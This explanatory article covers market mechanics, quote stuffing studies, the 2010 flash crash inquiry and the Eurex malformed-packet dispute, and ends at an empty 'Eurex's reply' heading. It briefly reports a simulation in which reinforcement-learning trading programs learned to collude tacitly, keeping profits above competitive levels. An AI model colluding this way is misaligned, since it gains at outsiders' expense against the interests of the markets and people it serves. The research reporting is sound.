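# Winning by Degrading Rivals in Algorithmic Markets and Auctions

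## How electronic markets work and why harming a rival can pay

Computer programs do most of the buying and selling in the world's large stock and futures markets. Automated auctions also sell space in blockchains (public ledgers that record transactions in batches) and advertising slots on web pages. In all these markets, programs compete for things that only one can have, such as a share at an out-of-date price or the top slot on a page. A program can win by offering more money or by reacting sooner. It can also win by degrading a rival, which means making a competitor's system slower, worse informed, poorer or unable to take part. Some ways of doing this are crimes, some break only an exchange's rulebook, and some are still disputed. Whether any of them is profitable depends a good deal on how the market works.

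### The order book

For each stock or futures contract, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the buy and sell orders waiting to trade. Most are limit orders, which state whether to buy or sell, how much, and the worst price the trader will accept. The exchange ranks orders by price and then by arrival time, a rule called price-time priority. If two traders each offer 100 shares at $10.00, a buyer willing to pay $10.00 gets the shares of the seller whose offer arrived first. If a third seller offers shares at $9.99, that offer goes ahead of both.

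Traders can send, change or cancel orders at any moment. The exchange's computer, called the matching engine, handles these messages one at a time and pairs buyers with sellers.

### From a trader's computer to the public feed

Deutsche Börse, which runs the derivatives exchange Eurex and the stock market Xetra, publishes a lot of detail about its trading system, T7, so an order sent there is a useful example. The order starts on a trading firm's server in the same data centre as the exchange. A cable carries it to an access switch, a device that many firms plug into. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), these cables differ in length by at most 35 centimetres, or 1.75 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of travel time.

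The access switch is the first place where traders share capacity. Eurex has nine of them for incoming orders on each half of its duplicated network, and each sends its traffic through an uplink to a distribution switch. An access switch starts forwarding a packet before it has fully arrived, so the packet whose first bytes arrive first occupies the uplink while the others wait.

A message then passes through a gateway to the matching engine. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, describe much the same route at the London Stock Exchange. Gateways there check each message and translate it for the engine, and a sequencer merges the streams from several gateways into a single queue for each stock. The engine must process each queue one message at a time, even if a million messages arrive at the same instant, because price-time priority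 depends on which came first.

On T7, throughput falls at each successive stage an order passes through. It is typically about 8,000 messages per millisecond at the gateway's network card, about 500 at the entrance to the matching engine and about 300 where matching starts. When messages arrive faster than a stage can process them, they queue, and traders need longer to place or cancel orders.

The queues come from very short bursts. T7 divides its products into partitions, each with its own gateway and engine. In the busiest second that Deutsche Börse's *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025) lists for a single Xetra partition, 20,000 requests arrived, an average of 20 per millisecond, which is less than a tenth of what the engine can start processing. But if a hundred messages arrive together just ahead of a cancellation, they delay it by about a third of a millisecond, even if they concern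 other products in the same partition. That is a very long delay in Eurex's most active products, where Deutsche Börse counts around ten firms that react within 43 nanoseconds of the fastest time its own equipment allows.

Once the engine has processed the order, it sends a private reply to the trader and an update to the public data feed. T7 sends the public update first, by a median of 7.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for trades, so a trader whose order has just been executed usually has no head start on everyone else.

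The public feed also has a bottleneck. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) studies more than a year of data on one heavily traded futures contract at the Chicago exchange CME. The exchange's matching engine often processes consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart, but the machine that publishes them sends at most one packet roughly every 7.5 microseconds. When transactions arrive in a burst, the publishing delay grows about tenfold.

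The packets then reach the trading firms, which have to read them. A firm whose software handles every packet in under 7.5 microseconds never falls behind, but a slower one does. When Maciejewski fed the real packet timings into a simulated receiver that needed 32 microseconds per packet, the slowest one per cent of packets took at least four to five times that long. Each firm runs its own receiver, but the traffic it has to read comes from everyone who trades. Maciejewski leaves open why orders reach the engine so close together, so the measurements show that the bottleneck exists but not whether anyone uses it against a rival.

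In the United States, the same share trades on many exchanges at once. A trader can buy each exchange's direct feed or rely on a slower consolidated feed that combines their prices. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) describes the resulting gap in information and lists travel times between data centres. Between Carteret and Mahwah in New Jersey, about 35 miles apart, light takes 186 microseconds and a signal in optical fibre takes 272. All these delays add to a trader's latency, the time between an event in the market and the trader's system detecting it or acting on it.

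### Why the first to a stale price takes everything

Market makers are firms that keep offers to buy and to sell in the book and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at $10.00, and then news arrives that makes each share worth $10.10. The offer is now stale, and until the market maker cancels it, whoever buys the shares makes 100 times 10 cents, or $10. The market maker sends a cancellation and several buyers send orders, all to the same engine. If a buyer's order arrives first, it takes all 100 shares, which traders call sniping. The next buyer, perhaps a microsecond behind, gets nothing, and the market maker gets a notice that it was too late to cancel.

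A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York both track the S&P 500 share index. When the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a few milliseconds to follow, and in that time a trader can profit by buying one and selling the other. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) counted about a thousand of these opportunities a day, worth some $75 million a year. As firms got much faster between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed.

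Normal market data show only the winners of these races. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange for 350 large stocks over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts. A typical stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races took up 0.043 seconds of a stock's trading day but accounted for about a fifth of trading in these stocks. Six firms won 82% of the races.

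The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated to the world's stock markets and estimated that races are worth around $5 billion a year in total, so a tactic that slightly shifts the odds in many races could earn a lot.

In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because a later one went through a faster gateway. A trader could try to exploit this by sending copies of an order through several gateways at once. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign of anyone doing so, and their best guess is that traders avoid it because the exchange would easily notice.

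### Four ways to degrade a rival

Economists study this kind of behaviour more generally as sabotage. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gurtler, 2012) defines it as a deliberate act that reduces a rival's chance of winning. The saboteur can make the rival's efforts less effective, make them more expensive, or deny the rival resources. For electronic markets, it is more useful to classify sabotage by mechanism, because a defence against one mechanism may not work against another.

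1. Clog a channel that the rival shares. The attacker fills a link, a queue or a data feed so that the rival's orders or information arrive late. Quote stuffing, which means sending and cancelling orders in bulk to slow others down, works this way.
2. Falsify the information the rival relies on. The standard case is spoofing: placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand.
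3. Exhaust the rival's money. An advertiser might click on a competitor's advertisements until the competitor's budget for the day has gone.
4. Exploit or disable the rival's software. The attacker finds an input that makes the rival's program crash, or one to which it reliably reacts badly.

Clogging a channel and crashing a program are infrastructure attacks, which work by impairing networks, queues or software, whatever anyone believes about prices. Spoofing works by misleading traders and leaves the infrastructure intact. These categories can overlap. A flood of insincere orders can slow a rival and mislead it at the same time, and a false price that triggers a badly written trading program fits both the second and fourth descriptions.

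Clogging a queue delays everyone in it, including the attacker, so the attacker gains only if it is delayed less than its rivals. It may send its own order just ahead of the flood, or reach the engine through a different switch from the rival's. It may also be able to skip its own junk messages in the public feed, while everyone else has to read them to find out that they are junk.

Ordinary competition hurts rivals too, but when one bidder outbids another, the seller gets a better price and the loser was free to bid higher. Competition on speed is harder to distinguish from degrading a rival, because being faster doesn't make the prize any bigger. *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2014) opens with an old joke about two high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade in tiny fractions of a second) who meet a lion. One puts on running shoes, explaining that he only needs to outrun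 the other. Budish and colleagues regard the whole race for speed as a waste, since all the traders would be better off if none of them invested in it. Still, the faster trader doesn't delay the slower trader's order. Degrading a rival is more like tying the other trader's laces together, because it makes the rival's system perform worse than it would have if left alone.

Traders can profit from weaker competition by colluding or by degrading a rival. Colluding traders compete less aggressively with each other at outsiders' expense, while a trader that degrades a rival gains at that rival's expense. Trading programs can learn to collude without being told to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward.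 The programs sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement. Goldstein (2026) describes this as learning to trade less aggressively against each other.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists studied how harming a rival can pay before most trading was electronic. Competition lawyers used to worry mostly about predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones give up, then raises prices again. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm can often do better by raising its rivals' costs, for instance through a compulsory product standard that it can meet at almost no cost.

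Raising a rival's costs has several advantages for the attacker. The rival doesn't have to leave the market, because higher costs soon lead it to produce less, and the attacker can raise its own price or take market share immediately. The attacker doesn't have to endure a period of losses, so it doesn't need more money than the victim. Some of the damage is hard to reverse, which makes the threat more believable. Salop and Scheffman thought courts would find some of these cases easier than predatory pricing cases, because customers don't get even temporarily low prices.

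Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A tactic pays if, at the dominant firm's current output, it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Write *e* for the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price goes up 1%, *f* for the percentage by which the small firms expand their output when the price goes up 1%, and *s* for the dominant firm's market share. The condition is then:

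rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in own average cost > 1 + *e* / (*f* × (1 − *s*))

If the dominant firm has half the market, and *e* = 0.5 and *f* = 1, the right-hand side is 2. A tactic that costs the dominant firm $1 per unit is then profitable if it costs the small firms more than $2 per unit. So a firm can profit from a tactic that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its rivals' costs sufficiently more.

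Races for stale prices are a more extreme setting than the one Salop and Scheffman had in mind, because a trader who arrives a few microseconds late can lose the entire prize, while a shopkeeper with slightly higher costs loses only some sales.

### A race for ten dollars

If two equally fast traders try to buy the stale offer worth $10, each wins half the time, so the race is worth $5 to each on average. Menkveld and Zoican similarly assume that a sniper's order and a market maker's cancellation are equally likely to go first.

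Now suppose one of them floods a channel the other depends on, raising its own chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Its average winnings rise from $5 to $8, while the rival's fall from $5 to $2. The flood is profitable if it costs less than $3. The prize is the same size as before, so the attacker's extra $3 comes entirely from the rival.

In general, degrading a rival pays when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C* + *E*

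where *p*₀ is the attacker's chance of winning without the act, *p*₁ the chance with it, *V* the value of the prize, *C* the cost of the act and *E* the expected penalty, meaning the size of the penalty times the probability of having to pay it. A one-in-a-hundred risk of a $100 fine makes *E* equal to $1, and the flood then has to cost less than $2. An exchange that charges message fees is raising *C*.

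The jump from 50% to 80% is invented, and a real flood might do much less. But if a race is worth £2, the London average, a 30-point increase in the chance of winning would bring in 60 pence per race, which leaves little to spend on flooding. A trader with the same advantage in all 537 daily races in one large stock would make about £320 a day. Such small gains per race favour tactics with a one-off cost, such as finding a weakness in a switch or in a rival's program, over tactics that cost money in every race.

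The rival can flood too. Suppose a flood costs $1 and two floods cancel each other out. If neither trader floods, each makes $5 on average. If only one does, it makes $7 and the other makes $2. If both do, each makes $4. Flooding is more profitable whatever the other trader does, so two traders who think only about their own profit will both flood, and each will make $1 less than if neither had. Flooding also delays other people's orders in the same queue, and neither trader counts the cost of that delay.

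## Quote stuffing in US stock markets

Quote stuffing is the best-known way of clogging a channel that rivals share. Trading programs certainly sent huge bursts of orders and canceled them almost at once, and around 2010 researchers counted hundreds of these bursts a day in US stocks. Why they happened is much harder to establish, because a faulty program or many programs reacting to the same event can produce a very similar burst, and public market data rarely identify who sent an order.

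### From a burst of orders to a late price

Suppose a stock trades at $10.00. A program offers 100 shares at $10.40, where nobody is likely to buy them, then cancels the offer and repeats this thousands of times. The exchange publishes each order and cancellation on its direct feed.

Rivals read that feed to keep their own copy of the order book up to date. Messages that a rival's program hasn't read yet wait in a buffer, a piece of memory that serves as a queue. If the program needs 10 microseconds per message, it can read 5,000 messages in 50 milliseconds. No queue forms if they arrive evenly over one second. But if they all arrive within 20 milliseconds, the program still has 30 milliseconds of reading left when the last one comes in, and any real price change behind them has to wait. By 2011 a typical price gap between Chicago and New York lasted only 7 milliseconds, which is shorter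 than that delay. If the buffer overflows, the computer loses messages, and the firm has to repair its copy of the book before relying on it again.

The sender avoids most of this wait because it receives a confirmation of each order from the exchange, with a reference number that its program can recognise quickly. *Stuff That Quote* (Williams, 2010) quotes an early description of this advantage by the market data company Nanex.

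Rivals can defend themselves by buying faster equipment or by writing software that skips updates far from the current price. Stuffing should therefore hurt slow firms more than fast ones. This limits how much a firm can earn from stuffing in races to trade at stale prices, since slow firms rarely win those races anyway.

The consolidated feed is a second possible target. US exchanges send their best prices and their trades to a central system called the Securities Information Processor, or SIP, which calculates the best price nationwide. The fastest firms calculate that price themselves from the exchanges' direct feeds, usually a millisecond or two sooner. David's *On High-Frequency Trading (Part II)* quotes Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, who says the gap arose because information travelled 40 miles to the SIP instead of 1,000 feet, and over a slower network.

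The offers at $10.40 would never reach the SIP, which carries only each exchange's best prices. To slow the SIP, the sender would have to keep changing the best price or the number of shares available at that price, and its orders there can trade before it cancels them. The sender gains only because it gets its own prices from the direct feeds, since it can't jump a queue inside the SIP.

Flooding exchanges with orders was cheap because they charged for executed trades but not for cancellations, as Mao Ye, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out in the university's announcement of his research, *High-frequency stock trading of little value to investors, public*. Investors who traded were in effect subsidising those who cancelled.

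### Nanex and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news to explain the swing. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

In *Quote Stuffing* (2013), Nanex recalled going through its recordings of that day's quotes and finding many stocks with more than 1,000 cancelled orders per second. The company then searched its data back to 2004 and found hundreds of thousands of similar cases, the earliest from July 2007. It coined the term "quote stuffing" for them in its first report on the crash.

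This led to a theory that such bursts had helped cause the crash. Princeton CITP, in *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the stock-market "flash crash?"*, compared the bursts to an attack in which someone floods a computer with requests until it stops responding, though it said the bursts may have been accidental. Nanex had seen as many as 5,000 quotes for one stock in a single second. Hunsader told reporters, in a story carried by elEconomista, that bursts usually affected only half a dozen stocks at a time, and that 50 stocks in the same second would overwhelm the system.

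In the official inquiry, the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulators of stocks and futures, disagreed. They blamed nervous markets and one very large, aggressively executed sale of stock-index futures. According to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), they said that deliberate attempts to overwhelm exchanges had played no role, and that most of the unusual activity was traders withdrawing their quotes. US authorities later named a London futures trader's spoofing as another contributing cause.

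That afternoon, New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities reached the consolidated feed from 5 to more than 20 seconds late, while the exchange's private feeds lagged by about 8 milliseconds. The inquiry argued that the fast firms that supplied most of the market's liquidity used private feeds, so late public prices could not have made them withdraw. In its report, which was worded a bit more carefully than the press summary, the inquiry accepted that the delays would have influenced firms that did use the consolidated feed, but found that the evidence did not support the idea that the delays had triggered the crash.

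Gregg Berman, who led the SEC's investigation, stood by the conclusion that quote stuffing was not to blame for the flash crash (*Quote stuffing not to blame for flash crash, Berman insists*). Nanex objected that the report lacked the detail needed to find the real cause (*Did Order Stuffing Cause Flash Crash?*, Benefits Canada).

The inquiry's argument about the crash is fairly convincing, but it doesn't establish whether quote stuffing was profitable on ordinary days. A trader with a private feed would want a delay that slows the public feed but not private ones.

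In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) later re-examined part of the question using data recorded to the millisecond. They agreed with the inquiry that the big futures sale and unsettled market conditions were enough to explain the fall. They also found that the volume of messages in the futures market that day was not dramatically different from that on 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number but prices didn't collapse in the same way. However, this comparison covers futures, and the bursts Nanex reported were in stocks.

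Aldrich and colleagues did find that reports in the consolidated feed of trades in a large S&P 500 tracking fund became increasingly out of date, starting at about the moment the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have pulled out because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, then returned once the labels showed which prices were old. Or heavy trading may have caused some firms to fall behind in reporting their trades, since the late reports concerned trades made away from the exchanges. Neither explanation requires quote stuffing. Aldrich and colleagues didn't choose between them and called their observations "preliminary and tenuous".

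### How often bursts happened

Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (*Quote Stuffing*, 2016) searched US stock data from 2010 for sudden spikes in quoting and compared trading conditions during them with normal conditions. They found spikes on every trading day, and over 74% of the securities listed on US exchanges had at least one during the year. During a spike, orders were smaller and didn't last as long, trading was more expensive, and prices fluctuated more.

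The 74% figure includes every stock with at least one episode during the year. It shows how widespread the spikes were but is little help in estimating how much of the time a typical stock was affected.

Gao and Mizrach (2017), in *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, give daily numbers. They used Nasdaq's direct feed for about 7,000 stocks and funds from 2008 to 2016, divided into minutes. For each stock they counted rapid cancellations, roughly those belonging to chains of messages less than 50 milliseconds apart. A minute qualified as quote stuffing if it met these conditions:

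- The count was at least 30 standard deviations above the stock's average for the same minute of the day over the previous 22 days. (The standard deviation measures how much a number normally varies.)
- There were at least 500 rapid cancellations.
- The news agency Reuters had published no story about the stock on that day, the day before or the day after.

Bursts that hit both the buy and sell sides of the order book counted as two events. There were 673 events a day on average in 2008, 911 in 2010 and 917 in 2011, the peak year, when they affected 273 stocks and funds a day. The average fell to 664 in 2012 and to about 200 from 2013 to 2016, which was 30% of the 2008 level. In those last four years, events affected 85 stocks and funds a day.

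Some bursts were much bigger than the definition required. On 11 August 2010, Google's shares had five bursts, each with more than 330,000 cancellations in a minute, or about 5,500 a second, in line with Nanex's figure. White Mountains Insurance, whose shares were traded far less heavily, had 28 bursts of more than 100,000 cancellations on 19 April 2010.

These counts end in 2016, when they had already dropped by more than two thirds from their peak, so they are a poor guide to how common such bursts are in 2026. The recent measurements from Eurex and the Chicago exchange CME show that messages still arrive in sharp bursts, but they cover other markets and don't count floods of cancelled orders.

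### What happened to prices and to the feed

Gao and Mizrach compared each stock's trading in the minute after a burst with the same minute on the previous day. The table gives the 90th percentile for 2008 to 2016, the value that only one case in ten exceeds. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest buying prices during the minute, as a percentage of the price. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

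| Exchange | Range, day before | Range, after burst | Spread, day before | Spread, after burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 0.43% | 1.11% | 1.21% | 1.55% |
| NYSE | 0.32% | 0.55% | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Arca | 0.47% | 1.11% | 1.46% | 1.90% |
| Amex | 0.99% | 2.61% | 2.80% | 3.32% |

The median spread on Nasdaq rose less, from 0.200% to 0.234%. For a $20 share, that is an increase from 4.0 cents to about 4.7.

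Conditions got worse on all four exchanges, although Gao and Mizrach detected the bursts only on Nasdaq. They describe this as harm spreading from one exchange to the others. An outside event that unsettled the stock everywhere and also caused the burst would probably produce the same pattern. The Reuters filter can remove only some of these events.

Trading increased during bursts, even the largest ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that floods of messages block other people's trades. Fast traders' share of the volume also rose. On average, each extra 1,000 cancellations came with 420 more shares traded by fast traders, and Gao and Mizrach suspect this reflects a strategy. But cancellations accounted for only about 2% of the variation in fast trading over the whole period, and the link was much stronger in 2013 than in any other year. Busy stocks also naturally have more cancellations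 and more fast trading, because market makers cancel and replace their offers whenever the price moves.

They also tested whether bursts slowed the SIP, using more precise time stamps that became available in August 2015. It took about 80,000 additional messages across the whole market to delay the SIP by one millisecond. When a stock was being stuffed, 268 rapid cancellations in that stock were associated with the same delay. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that bursts make other traders worse informed.

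The result is weaker than the averages suggest. The effect of stuffing was statistically significant in only 11% to 15% of the cases tested, and in about 30% for stocks with at least five events on the same day in 2015. Part of the effect may also come from using the longest delay seen for that stock in the minute as the measure. A minute with thousands of quotes offers many more chances to catch a long delay than a minute with ten, even if the SIP is running at the same speed in both.

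### Stocks that shared a channel

Ye and two graduate students, Jiading Gai and Chen Yao, devised a better test of intent. In 2010 Nasdaq split its data feed into six channels by the first letter of a stock's ticker symbol. The first channel carried symbols starting with A or B, the second C and D, the third E to I, and so on. Apple (AAPL) and Amazon (AMZN) shared a channel, while Microsoft (MSFT) was in another.

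News about technology companies should increase traffic in all three of those stocks, but news is unlikely to affect companies according to their first letter. A trader who wanted rivals to see Apple's price late, however, could flood any stock in Apple's channel. If stocks in the same channel have bursts of traffic together, beyond what traffic in the rest of the market would explain, the cause is probably related to the channel.

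The data covered 2,377 stocks, minute by minute, for 55 trading days from 19 March to 7 June 2010. For each stock, Gai, Yao and Ye added up the messages of only the other stocks in its channel, so that the stock's traffic wouldn't be correlated with itself. They used regression to remove the part of the channel's traffic that followed the whole market, then tested whether the stock's own traffic rose and fell with what was left. They repeated the test with the five channels the stock did not belong to, where they expected to find no link. Traffic did move together within channels. Ye fairly described this as evidence "consistent with" quote stuffing.

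David (2014), in *Know Thy Model*, argued that the channel effect in the original study was no evidence of quote stuffing. He generated random message counts, with no stuffing, for six imaginary channels of 396 stocks each and ran the same test on them. When every stock had the same average traffic, the test showed no channel effect. When some stocks were much busier than others and the busy ones changed each day, as happens in real markets, it showed effects about as large as the original study's.

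This is a useful check, but it proves less than David thought. As he describes the simulation, he drew a new number of busy stocks each day and filled each channel accordingly. If he drew separately for each channel, he built in the pattern that the test detected, because stocks in the same channel tended to be busy on the same days. The simulation shows that something other than stuffing could produce the result, but not why real stocks with the same first letter would get busy on the same days.

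Two of David's other objections are harder to answer. The study counted all messages, including those for orders that traded, while stuffing consists of orders that don't trade. David also thought a stuffer would want to flood every channel except the one with the stock it was trading. Whether he is right depends on the stuffer's plan, because flooding the other channels would slow rivals who watch several stocks at once, while flooding the same channel would delay the price of the stock itself.

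Even if the channel effect is real, it needn't be deliberate. Suppose an innocent burst of messages in one stock slows a channel. Market makers in the channel's other stocks notice that their prices are late and cancel their offers to be safe, which adds more messages to the channel. Traffic would then move together by first letter even though nobody planned it. The design separates feed-related causes from ordinary news well, but it can't show whether a slowdown was deliberate.

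### Bugs and crowds

Egginton and colleagues also give an innocent explanation, in which two programs keep changing their prices in response to each other. Suppose both are designed to make the lowest offer. One offers shares at $10.00, the other cancels its offer and moves to $9.99, the first moves to $9.98, and so on until the price is too low for either to sell. Both then return to $10.00 and start again. If each reaction takes 100 microseconds, the pair will change prices 10,000 times a second, filling their rivals' buffers as an attack would.

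Many traders acting at once can have the same effect. The busiest minute in Gao and Mizrach's data came at 13:10 on 23 April 2013, when Nasdaq's feed carried more than 8.2 million messages. Hackers had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account that day and posted a false report of an attack on the White House. Gao and Mizrach also use that day's data to illustrate how trading volume typically behaves around quote stuffing. Their filter excludes stocks that Reuters has written about. It removed all of Apple's more than 100 bursts between 2008 and 2012, but a shock to the whole market could easily get past it.

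About 30% of the events were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers in these funds have to change their prices each time the basket changes in value, so they normally cancel a lot of orders. The SEC estimated that in 2012 there were about 72 cancellations per trade in these funds on Nasdaq, compared with about 18 in ordinary stocks.

None of this rules out deliberate stuffing. Proving it would require knowing who sent the burst, what else that trader bought or sold in the same milliseconds, and whether the burst delayed rivals more than it delayed the trader. An internal message explaining the plan would be even stronger evidence. Exchanges and regulators can obtain such records, but academics using Nasdaq's public feed mostly see anonymous orders.

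### What enforcement established

The SEC was looking into quote stuffing by 2010, and Nanex gave it software to help trace who was behind the bursts. That year the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, fined Trillium Brokerage Services and nine of its traders $2.26 million. It accused Trillium of creating a false appearance of supply and demand to lure others into trading. People sometimes cite this as a quote stuffing case because it involved orders the traders never meant to execute, but the alleged scheme targeted other traders' beliefs rather than market infrastructure.

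The closest thing to a penalty for quote stuffing came in June 2014, when US exchanges penalized Citadel Securities, one of the country's largest market makers. The firm paid $800,000 in total over several trading problems, including bursts of about 10,000 orders per second that its systems had sent two or three times a day. The exchanges treated the bursts as a failure by the firm to control its own systems, and Citadel settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case established that the firm had repeatedly sent these bursts, but not that it had meant to slow anyone down or had profited from doing so.

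In January 2017 Citadel Securities paid $22.6 million to settle a separate SEC case over how it filled small investors' orders. Two of its programs had used differences between the consolidated feed and the faster direct feeds, and did not give those investors the best price the firm could see. The case shows that a firm with better data could profit from delays in public prices, but the SEC did not accuse Citadel of causing those delays.

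## The dispute over malformed packets at Eurex

In March 2025 the Paris trading firm Mosaic Finance publicly accused Eurex, Europe's largest derivatives exchange, of letting some of Mosaic's rivals flood its network with malformed packets. A malformed packet is a piece of network traffic that breaks the format rules, so an exchange can't process it as an order. Eurex denies the accusation.

Researchers studying quote stuffing had to infer the senders' behaviour from anonymous data. In the Eurex dispute, a competitor says it tried the tactic itself, and Eurex has since confirmed in writing that it allowed traders to send a closely related kind of traffic, with no set limit. The two sides still disagree about whether this traffic broke the rules and whether it caused damage.

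### Starting an order before reading the news

An access switch gives its uplink to the packet whose first bytes arrive first, so a firm gains by starting to send a packet as early as possible, even before it knows whether it wants to trade. Traders call this speculative triggering.

The technique works because the bytes of a packet arrive in sequence. On a 10-gigabit-per-second line, each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds. The first eight bytes of a market data packet only alert the receiving hardware that a packet is coming. The address comes next and identifies the data stream. The packet's length follows, and is a clue to whether the packet reports a trade or just a single new order. According to Deutsche Börse, the price and quantity may arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit.

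A firm that waits to read the price before sending an order will lose to one that starts sending at the first bit of the incoming packet and fills in the rest as it reads. Fast firms do this with programmable chips that can read one packet and write another at the same time. But if the price gives the firm no reason to trade, it has already sent part of an order it doesn't want. Deutsche Börse found that firms were sending transactions "purely to reserve switch priority", which put a heavy load on its trading system, T7.

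### The discard addresses

Eurex's *Introduction of a framework to confine Speculative Triggering*, a February 2020 circular to its members, announced a way for traders to discard unwanted packets. The exchange set aside a range of network addresses as discard addresses, and the first switch drops any packet a trader sends to one of them. Eurex also began to put flags near the front of its market data packets to mark those that reported a trade or a change in the spread.

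In a standard packet, a flag has fully arrived about 19 nanoseconds after the first bit, while the destination address of an outgoing packet starts to leave about 30 nanoseconds after that packet's first bit. So even a firm that started its reply the instant the news began to arrive would have about 11 nanoseconds to read the flag and choose whether to send the reply to the exchange or have it discarded. An outgoing packet's header also contains a checksum, which is calculated from the rest of the header, including the destination address, but is sent just before that address. Eurex therefore gave each gateway a discard address that produces the same checksum as the gateway's real one.

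Eurex attached two conditions. Packets had to be well formed, even those sent to a discard address. Each order-entry line could send at most 25,000 Ethernet frames per second and 300,000 per minute, including discarded frames. A frame is the part of a packet that follows the eight alerting bytes. Eurex later raised the limits to 30,000 per second and 600,000 per minute.

The pandemic and the volatile markets of March 2020 delayed the flags and addresses. Eurex's *Framework to confine Speculative Triggering* (2020) set 13 July as the new date for the addresses. Far fewer packets reached the matching engines after that, according to Deutsche Börse, and traders sent a growing share of their packets to be discarded. Eurex later added a flag for trades of a single contract, and speculative reactions to those trades fell sharply in several of its main futures.

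This was quite a clever design. It let firms keep guessing but stopped most of their wrong guesses from using up shared capacity. It also left the reward for an early first byte unchanged.

### What Mosaic alleges

Mosaic says some firms found a way to start even earlier. The trade publication Global Trading reported in *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* that Mosaic claims these firms send millions of malformed fragments every second over three dedicated order lines. Each fragment consists of only a header or the bytes before it, and never becomes a full frame. Eurex's limit applied to frames, so by Mosaic's account the exchange's counters didn't register the fragments. Mosaic calls the practice "corrupt speculative triggering".

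A later article, Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, explains how the fragments are supposed to help. When a real market data packet arrives, the trader's chip uses a fragment it has already sent as the start of a real order. The order then appears to have started a few nanoseconds before the event that prompted it, which is impossible for a trader who waits for the data before starting to send, however fast the hardware.

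Mosaic's best-known figures come from its own tests. It puts the gain at 3.2 nanoseconds, and says that over ten trading sessions in April and May 2024, how often it was first into the order book for futures on the DAX, the German share index, rose from 7% to 28%. It extrapolated across its strategies and estimated a shortfall of €75 million a year.

Later reports give other figures. Global Trading's December 2025 article reports a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds in laboratory tests and a cost to market participants of up to €100 million. *Déjà Queue*, a report by the consultancy Celent, gives Mosaic's estimate that the firms that kept to the rules have together lost €75 million to €100 million a year since 2022. It is unclear whose loss the €75 million is, because Global Trading's first article describes it as Mosaic's own shortfall in one place and as a loss to market participants in another.

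The claimed time savings are easier to believe than the claimed sums of money. At this line speed, the eight bytes that precede a frame take exactly 6.4 nanoseconds to send, and half of them take 3.2, so both time figures are about what a trader would save by sending those bytes in advance. Such a small lead could also be decisive. Deutsche Börse measured how often a packet overtakes an earlier one on the same access switch and saw no overtaking once the gap exceeded 3 nanoseconds.

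The jump from 7% to 28% is plausible too, for the same reason, but ten sessions is a short test and Mosaic had an interest in the outcome. The test also can't show how many rivals were using the same tactic. If three equally fast firms were already using it and Mosaic joined them, Mosaic would expect to come first about a quarter of the time, which is close to the 28% it reports. That is only a guess, and other combinations of firms and speeds would also fit.

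The €75 million is the weakest figure. If the whole shortfall came from winning 7% of races instead of 28%, the races Mosaic took part in would have to be worth around €357 million a year. That is roughly 8% of Aquilina and colleagues' estimate for races in all the world's stock markets. Their estimate leaves out futures, so Mosaic's figure isn't impossible, but €357 million is a lot for one firm's races on one exchange. The extrapolation also seems to assume that rivals wouldn't respond. If every fast firm adopted the tactic, their head starts would cancel out and Mosaic would again be competing on ordinary speed.

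### Reactions that came before the news

Mosaic first became suspicious because of data that Eurex's parent company published, according to Celent's account of a Mosaic white paper. The reaction times of the fastest traders had fallen from about 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years, and some were below zero.

A reaction time of 2 nanoseconds isn't proof of anything improper, since the permitted kind of speculative triggering also begins with the first bit. A negative reaction time is odder. Stefan Schlamp, head of quantitative analytics at Eurex, attributed negative values to causes including differences in cable length, random noise and rounding, but Mosaic was not persuaded.

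Schlamp's explanation works for orders that appear only slightly early. Deutsche Börse calculates a reaction time by taking the total delay between two measuring points and subtracting the shortest delay its equipment allows, which was 2,787 nanoseconds in February 2025. Its order-entry cables can differ by 1.75 nanoseconds and its network clocks agree to within about one nanosecond, so a firm with a slightly short cable could seem to react a nanosecond or two too soon. An order sent for an unrelated reason could also happen to leave just before a piece of news. But these errors would not make the same few firms appear 4 or 5 nanoseconds early day after day. If that pattern appeared in the data, Mosaic's explanation would be much better.

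### Eurex's reply

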